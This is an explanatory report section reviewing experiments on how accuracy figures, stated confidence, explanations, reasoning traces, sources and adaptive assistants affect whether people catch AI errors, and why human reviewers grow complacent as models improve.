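A published accuracy figure or a stated confidence such as "I'm not sure" can give some clue about whether an answer is right, which a friendly manner does not. If people accept wrong answers because they have little besides style to judge them by, this information might make them more careful. The experiments suggest that an overall accuracy figure helps people choose a model, but doesn't help them decide which of its answers to doubt. Stating confidence in each answer can help with that, if it is informative and people see it.

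### One figure for every answer

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people follow a model more when they believe it is more accurate. In the first experiment, 1,994 people read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some people learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, but the stated accuracy was always true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for these dates.

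People who read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. Nearly all the clear differences were between these two sets of groups, so a difference of a few points seems to matter little. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect.

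An overall accuracy figure is the same for every prediction, so it gives people no reason to accept one prediction more readily than another. The extra switching was therefore probably to both right and wrong predictions. It may still have helped, because the model was right 80% of the time and only 3.4% of participants did as well in the first half of the experiment.

An overall figure can make a person more selective if she compares it with her confidence in her own answer. Suppose the translator disagrees with a 90% accurate model on a yes/no question, and their errors are unrelated. If she is 70% sure of her answer, and rightly so, the chance that the model is right is

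(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

and she should switch. If she is 95% sure, the same calculation gives 32%, and she should keep her answer. The rule is to follow the model whenever its accuracy is higher than her own confidence. But a non-expert seldom has good reason to be 95% sure, so in practice she would accept nearly everything.

### Choosing between models

Accuracy figures are more useful when people have several systems to choose from. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy figure of about 65% or 90% for each system. All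 the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and fail in use.

The table shows the percentage of delegated decisions that went to a bad system. The last column shows what that percentage would be if people picked at random among the systems with the high figure.

| Bad systems among the ten | No figures shown | Figures shown | Random pick among high figures |
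|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 75.0 |

The figures helped people avoid bad systems, though less so when most systems were bad. They can't fully explain a result as low as 5.5%. They did not detectably change how often people delegated. Another group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system among the ten. This group still delegated only 58% of their decisions, which lost them the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30.

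People delegated before they saw the system's answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have spotted a wrong one. It suggests that a score can help people choose a model even if it doesn't help them decide which answers to believe.

### Certificates and trust labels

Most people won't study a table of benchmark results, so researchers have also tested simple labels. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased their trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* likewise found that a certification label increased trust and intention to use AI. But *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect, except among people who trusted the issuing institution.

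Those labels mostly certify a system as a whole. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested a label closer to AILuminate's grades, with three levels for data security and privacy. The 102 participants rated an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, and trusted them more when the label showed a higher level. They trusted products without a label about as much as those with the middle level, so a label could lower trust as well as raise it.

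These results concern trust and intentions, and none shows that people became better at rejecting wrong answers. A label could make people less careful if they read more into it than it covers, as they easily might with AILuminate's grades. According to OwnYourAI's summary of an experiment on certification, unreliable performance reduced trust more sharply when the system had a certificate.

### Learning from experience

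People can also judge a model by seeing how often it is right. Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. From then on, the accuracy figure they had read at the start explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's predictions. In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. The more it had got right, the more often people switched on the next 20 dates, which were the same for everyone.

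People who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more often after seeing it get only 80% of its predictions right, probably because it had still done better than they had. Twenty predictions are also a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right, so an unlucky start could discourage people from relying on a good model.

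*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's trust from one answer to the next. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and immediately learned whether the AI had been right.

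The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who believed every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly. A control group that saw only answers following this normal pattern judged 89% correctly, so people learned to use the confidence figures very well.

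Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 normal ones. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly. If the 78% includes the five misleading answers, those could account for most of the drop in accuracy. But the effect on bets lasted. In a comparison that varied the number of misleading answers, people who had seen five were judging 90% of answers correctly after question 40, close to the control group's 92%, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8.

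Five right answers given with very low confidence reduced people's later earnings less than confidently wrong answers did. After the misleading answers, people earned about 4.2 cents per question if the AI had been underconfident and 4.0 if it had been overconfident, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other. When the AI was confidently wrong about only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other.

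People were betting on their own judgement, and they could bet that the AI was wrong, so a lower bet is not quite the same as less trust in the AI. Their caution was also reasonable, because five confident errors in a row gave them grounds to doubt the confidence figures, and they could not have known that the next 45 would be normal.

Chatbot users rarely get the feedback that made this learning possible. If the translator's chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and she eventually learns the truth about one answer in 20, she will discover, on average, one error in every 400 answers. If she checks 20 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

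The errors she discovers are also a biased sample. If the chatbot's advice leads her to claim a deduction she isn't entitled to, the tax office may write to her, but if it leads her to miss one she is entitled to, she will probably never find out. She is also least likely to check the wrong answers that look right, which are the ones she most needs to learn about.

Even regular feedback may not be enough for people to judge AI systems accurately. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants learned after every decision whether it was correct. Those who saw no accuracy figures still misjudged how many systems were bad, and their estimates did not significantly improve over the 30 decisions.

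### Confidence that doesn't reach the user

A model's confidence in each answer could help people without requiring them to learn from past mistakes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. The researchers measured each model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true. Chatbots don't usually display these figures. The researchers then showed people each question with the model's written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

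The study had 301 participants, who each rated 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues looked for two differences between people and models:

- The **calibration gap** is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own. If the model is 60% confident and the translator is 85% confident, the gap is 25 points. To see whose confidence was closer to the truth, the researchers compared the expected calibration error of each.
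- The **discrimination gap** is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with a statistic called AUC. Take one right and one wrong answer at random: AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 points both for people who thought they knew the subject well and for those who didn't. People also did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones:

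| | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The overestimates may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time would be less mistaken on easier questions.

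In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. An answer could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. As in *REL-A.I.*, people's confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference.

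Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as those where "I am not sure" had appeared with a low-confidence answer. Among these, both gaps were smaller for all three models. This evidence is promising but indirect, because no group of participants saw matched wording throughout. People who always saw it might learn to rely on it more, or might stop noticing it.

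The researchers offer two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound too sure, but they did not test either one. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model may also choose an answer first and then produce whatever text best supports it.

### Confidence labels that mislead

People's readiness to believe stated confidence is harmful when the confidence is misplaced. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label was what the researchers called "calibrated", meaning the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the advice was right with low confidence or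 wrong with high confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence.

Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance as how often people responded well to the advice, including by becoming more or less confident when they already agreed with it. The score was 0.47 for the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 for the miscalibrated ones.

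They summarise people's mistakes as odds ratios, which convert roughly into the following rates:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted by people who were wrong at first | about 65% | 15–20% |
| Wrong advice adopted by people who were right at first | about 30% | about 12% |

People adopted right advice about five times as often as wrong advice on the calibrated puzzles, but they adopted wrong advice more often than right advice on the miscalibrated ones. They followed the labels even though the labels were barely informative across the whole session, matching the truth on eight puzzles and contradicting it on seven.

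This result is weaker evidence about calibration than the paper's terms suggest. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident should still be wrong one time in ten, but each of those errors would count as miscalibrated in this study. The study compares labels that separate right answers from wrong ones with labels that do the reverse, and no real model could provide the first kind perfectly. It also had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than none. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

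Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between calibrated advice, at 2.21, and miscalibrated advice, at 2.09, was much smaller. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward high confidence more than accurate confidence.

### When can a calibration score improve reliance?

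A good calibration score can improve reliance only if the model's confidence is informative and the user sees it and understands it well enough to act on it. The two models from the earlier calibration example, each right on 70 of 100 questions, show why. One always states 70% confidence and is perfectly calibrated. The other states 95%, 70% or 50% and is somewhat overconfident. Suppose the translator can ask a tax adviser, who is always right, to check 20 of the answers.

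| | Errors the adviser finds | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% confident | 6 | 76 |
| Varied confidence, shown and understood | 11 | 81 |
| Varied confidence, not shown | 6 | 76 |
| Varied confidence, shown but partly misunderstood | 8 | 78 |

With the first model, she has to choose at random which answers to check. With the second, she can send the adviser the 20 answers with 50% confidence, of which 11 are wrong. In the last row, she uses half of the checks on those and spreads the other half over the remaining answers. If she can't see the second model's confidence, it is no better for her than the first.

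Calibration error still matters for deciding how much to check. If she took the second model's 95% at face value, she would expect two or three errors among those 50 answers instead of the actual ten, and might reasonably decide not to check any.

Even when users see and understand a model's confidence, its usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUC, which measures this separation, usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. The normal answers in the betting game would score about 0.96, so confidence is usually much less informative for real users than it was for those participants. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, the translator would keep about 36 right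 ones and two wrong ones, and discard 39 right ones to avoid 23 errors.

Confidence levels are hard to interpret. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium, so they used words instead of percentages. But people may also disagree about what "highly confident" means.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people react too weakly to confidence, exaggerating it could bring their beliefs closer to the truth. But exaggeration would also produce more confident errors, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the experiment did not look at how such errors affect people over time.

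A user who correctly doubts an answer needs a better alternative. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Wording the model's responses to match its confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not raise their accuracy when working with the model, because they didn't know enough to replace those answers with better ones. The translator who doubts an answer about her tax return can improve the return only if she can look up the rule or ask someone who knows it.

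## Do explanations, reasoning traces and sources help people catch errors?

Chatbots often give an explanation, a record of the model's reasoning or links to sources along with an answer. These could help the translator see that an answer is wrong, but they could also make every answer more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without these aids.

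### When is an answer worth checking?

In most earlier experiments, explanations either had no effect on overreliance or increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is not inevitable. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without the AI. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists a figure for each ingredient, the user still has to guess whether each figure is right.

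Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when correct answers paid more.

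Mazes suit explanations unusually well, because a false route has to cross a wall somewhere and anyone who traces it will find the mistake. An argument for a wrong tax rule may contain no such obvious flaw. So the cost of a check matters, but so does the chance that it reveals an error. In simplified form, a check is worth making when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

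Suppose the translator's chatbot is wrong about tax 10% of the time, an error would cost her $500, and opening a source would reveal 80% of errors. Checking the source is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 = $40 to her, so she should do it if it takes $10 worth of her time. Reading an explanation that reveals only 10% of errors is worth $5. If the chatbot were wrong only 2% of the time, checking the source would be worth $8, less than the $10 of time it takes, so she should stop. She therefore has less reason to check a better model, even if its sources are just as good.

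### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An imaginary language model called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. People could open the sources but couldn't search for themselves.

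The table gives percentages. The last column follows from the other two, because half of the answers were right.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Without any aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates in any one row.

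Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that drop. Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one.

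Whether explanations or sources lead to more correct answers depends on the model's accuracy. If people accepted answers at the same rates with a better model, explanations alone would beat sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would get 72% of questions right with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

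Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may just have been more careful, and nearly two thirds of them still accepted the wrong answer, even though the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. Finding the relevant sentence and comparing it with the answer takes more work than clicking a link. People spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a source and one minute on questions where they didn't.

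Some errors were visible in the explanation itself. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way. People accepted those three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when checking takes less effort, since a reader can notice a contradiction without looking anything up. However, the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so other features of those three questions may explain part of the difference. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

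### Sources matched to each claim

If people ignore sources because finding the relevant passage takes too long, software that finds it for them should help. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, PaperTrail, with 26 researchers at NASA. Each researcher edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration, and could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. For one draft, the chatbot's answers linked to passages in the papers, as many commercial chatbots' answers do. For the other, PaperTrail split each answer into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the papers and marked unsupported claims.

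PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text. The similarity between the original and edited drafts, where 1 means no changes, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, which is not a significant difference. The researchers also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that they lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. PaperTrail made it easier to find evidence for a claim but gave them many more claims to read.

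The similarity score measures how many words people changed, regardless of how important those words were. Someone who corrected one crucial figure would appear almost as reliant as someone who corrected nothing, so PaperTrail may have helped people fix errors without the study detecting it.

### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some developers show users the full trace, and others show a summary. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the US law-school admission test, with help from a chatbot that was right on five of them. The chatbot gave only its answer, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace followed by its answer.

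| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust the chatbot and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their scores. People who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more. The effort of checking can explain why summaries didn't help, because following a summary of a logical argument takes about as much thought as solving the problem.

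The account doesn't predict that full traces would lower people's scores, and the traces themselves may not have caused the lower scores. The traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. People who saw full traces also had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which both models gave the same answers, but one model's reasoning may still have been harder to follow.

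Of the participants who saw full traces, 35% said they had mostly taken the chatbot's answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they had worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. About one in ten people with full traces found them a burden, and one asked the chatbot to simplify.

Total scores don't show whether a trace makes people accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) designed a test that separates these effects. They showed high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems, a position similar to the translator's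 with tax law. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five formats had 25 participants.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
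| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments on both sides did. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. People who read two-sided arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, so those arguments would be the better choice where accepting an error is especially harmful.

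Neither result is secure, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two formats by about 7 points. The drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments was about that large, and the 15-point rise in right answers accepted with full traces was about twice as large.

An argument against an answer helps only if it is more convincing when the answer is wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, the answer to a calculus problem was right, and the case against it listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. If the answer had been wrong, the case against it might have exposed a real mistake. Readers who can tell a real mistake from a hypothetical one would benefit, but others might just doubt every answer more.

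Poor traces sometimes served as a warning. When people found a full trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. With summaries, accuracy was about the same either way (58% and 57%), perhaps because summarising a confused trace removes the signs of confusion. These groups are even smaller than the main ones, so the pattern needs testing in a larger study.

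### Warnings, highlighting and unstated answers

In the study that found ordinary advice from GPT-4o left people barely selective, Bo and colleagues also tested three changes to that advice:

- a disclaimer under every answer, reminding people to verify the information;
- red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability;
- an unstated answer, where the model argued for an option without naming it, so that people had to work out which one it meant.

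About 100 people received each version. The table shows how often they adopted the advice on law-school questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Version | Right advice adopted (%) | Wrong advice adopted (%) | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66 | 56 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 38 | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58 | 37 | 1.54 |

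Highlighting and unstated answers each reduced overreliance by 18 or 19 points, but people also adopted less of the right advice: 14 points less with highlighting and 8 points less with unstated answers. Those losses were not statistically significant. If they are real, neither method would suit a very accurate model. On yes/no questions, highlighting at these rates would increase the number of correct answers only if the model were right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements, and unstated answers only if it were right in fewer than about 70%.

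The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio, which is hard to explain by the effort of checking. The same sentence appeared under right and wrong answers, so it neither made checking easier nor indicated which answers to check. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. But the result may be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, and a warning icon didn't reduce trust in Liao and Sundar's experiment. Regular users may also learn to ignore a message that never changes.

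The jar task fits the account better. The advice left out the answer, so people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved towards helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary advice, and towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time, compared with 85%. Many people apparently decided that the advice was not worth the extra calculation. Leaving out the answer meant that all advice took more effort to use, but it did not make errors easier to find.

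### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

These aids treat every user alike, although some users trust a model too much and others too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested assistants that respond to the user's current level of trust. Laypeople used a simulated AI to answer science questions, and doctors used one to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. After each of 30 problems, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

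The doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. When trust was below 5, the adaptive assistant therefore explained why its answer was right. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

Both responses helped when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13 to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10 to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

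The account only partly explains why counterarguments help when trust is high. People who trust the AI completely see little point in checking its answers, and a counterargument gives them a reason to check. But a ten-second pause with no argument also reduced overreliance at high trust, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the experiment on science questions with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. When trust was very low or very high, the adaptive version raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. This experiment could give users better clues than the simulated one. The model answered each question ten times, and users saw a counterargument only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. If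 the model's answers vary more when it is wrong, the presence of a counterargument is itself a simple and useful warning.

A real chatbot would have to estimate users' trust without asking for a rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five methods that use the history of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. The researchers also measured how well each method detected very high or very low trust, using an F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases detected. No method scored above 0.50, the score a method would get if half of its alerts were false and it missed half of the real cases. The methods also used information about which answers were right, which a chatbot rarely has.

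If an assistant wrongly classified the translator's trust as too high, it would give her arguments against its own correct advice, and she might reject that advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be justified when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They suggest that future assistants compare a user's trust with the system's actual trustworthiness, which for the translator means its accuracy on the kind of tax question she is asking.

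## Can non-experts oversee models whose scores keep rising?

Trusting a very accurate model is often reasonable, but someone still has to catch its remaining errors. Many organisations have a person approve a model's answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose a freelancers' association adopts a tax chatbot and pays the translator to read each answer before a member receives it. She is still not a tax expert, and the errors she misses now harm other people.

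At first the chatbot is wrong in 10 of every 100 answers, and she catches half of the errors. A newer version is wrong in 2 of every 100. Like the earlier user who switched to a newer model, she becomes less careful, and she catches only a tenth of its errors.

| Per 100 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 |
| Errors she catches | 5 | 0.2 |
| Errors that reach members | 5 | 1.8 |

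Members are better off with the new version, and would be even if nobody reviewed it. But the translator now stops an error in one of every 500 answers, down from one in every 20.

That decline does more damage if the remaining errors are the serious ones. Suppose the old version makes ten errors per 100 answers, nine that cost a member a few dollars and one that leads to a large fine. The new version eliminates eight of the small errors, leaving one of each. Errors that lead to large fines now reach members 0.9 times per 100 answers, up from 0.5, even though the chatbot's accuracy has risen from 90% to 98%.

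### Why people stop checking reliable machines

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better machine. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models a person who can either follow a machine's advice or spend effort to find the right answer for certain. She checks only if the advice leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. She makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because she always checks, or with a perfect one, because its advice is always right. She makes mistakes only when the machine's accuracy is between these extremes, so a more accurate machine can lead to worse decisions.

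Suppose a check costs $2 of the translator's time and an error costs the association $50 in complaints. Checking pays only if the chatbot is wrong more than 4% of the time. At 5% she checks everything and no errors get through, but at 3% she stops checking and three errors per 100 get through. The association still saves money, because it loses $150 on errors instead of spending $200 on checks. But if each error also costs a member $500, the total loss is $1,650. The reviewer's incentives are wrong whenever other people bear most of the harm.

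People's attention can also lapse without any such calculation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at high or low, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

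That experiment mainly compares steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't establish that people scrutinize better machines less. Other studies support that claim more directly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

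Rare errors also give a reviewer little practice. If the translator reads 50 answers a day, she sees five errors a day with the old version and one with the new. At her new catch rate, she spots one error every ten working days. More practice might not help her, though. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review concludes that this bias affects both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

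### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each decided whether each of 44 job applicants was good enough at mathematics for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and were told which in their instructions. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results come from the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

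The table adds the paper's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI. The second row combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so confident mistakes count most against her.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 72.3 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
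| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, by about ten seconds. It is less clear that the two groups differed in accuracy. Their rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the gap in the confidence-weighted measure is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Recruiters with the weaker AI also did not click to open significantly more of each application. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the difference in time but not for the difference in accuracy.

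Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have changed how the recruiters worked. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the effect on time but not the effect on accuracy.

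Collins also concludes from the same numbers that recruiters using the 85%-accurate AI would have scored more than ten points higher if they had always followed it. They overrode it in about a quarter of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%, so they rejected a good deal of correct advice. They spent no more time than recruiters without AI.

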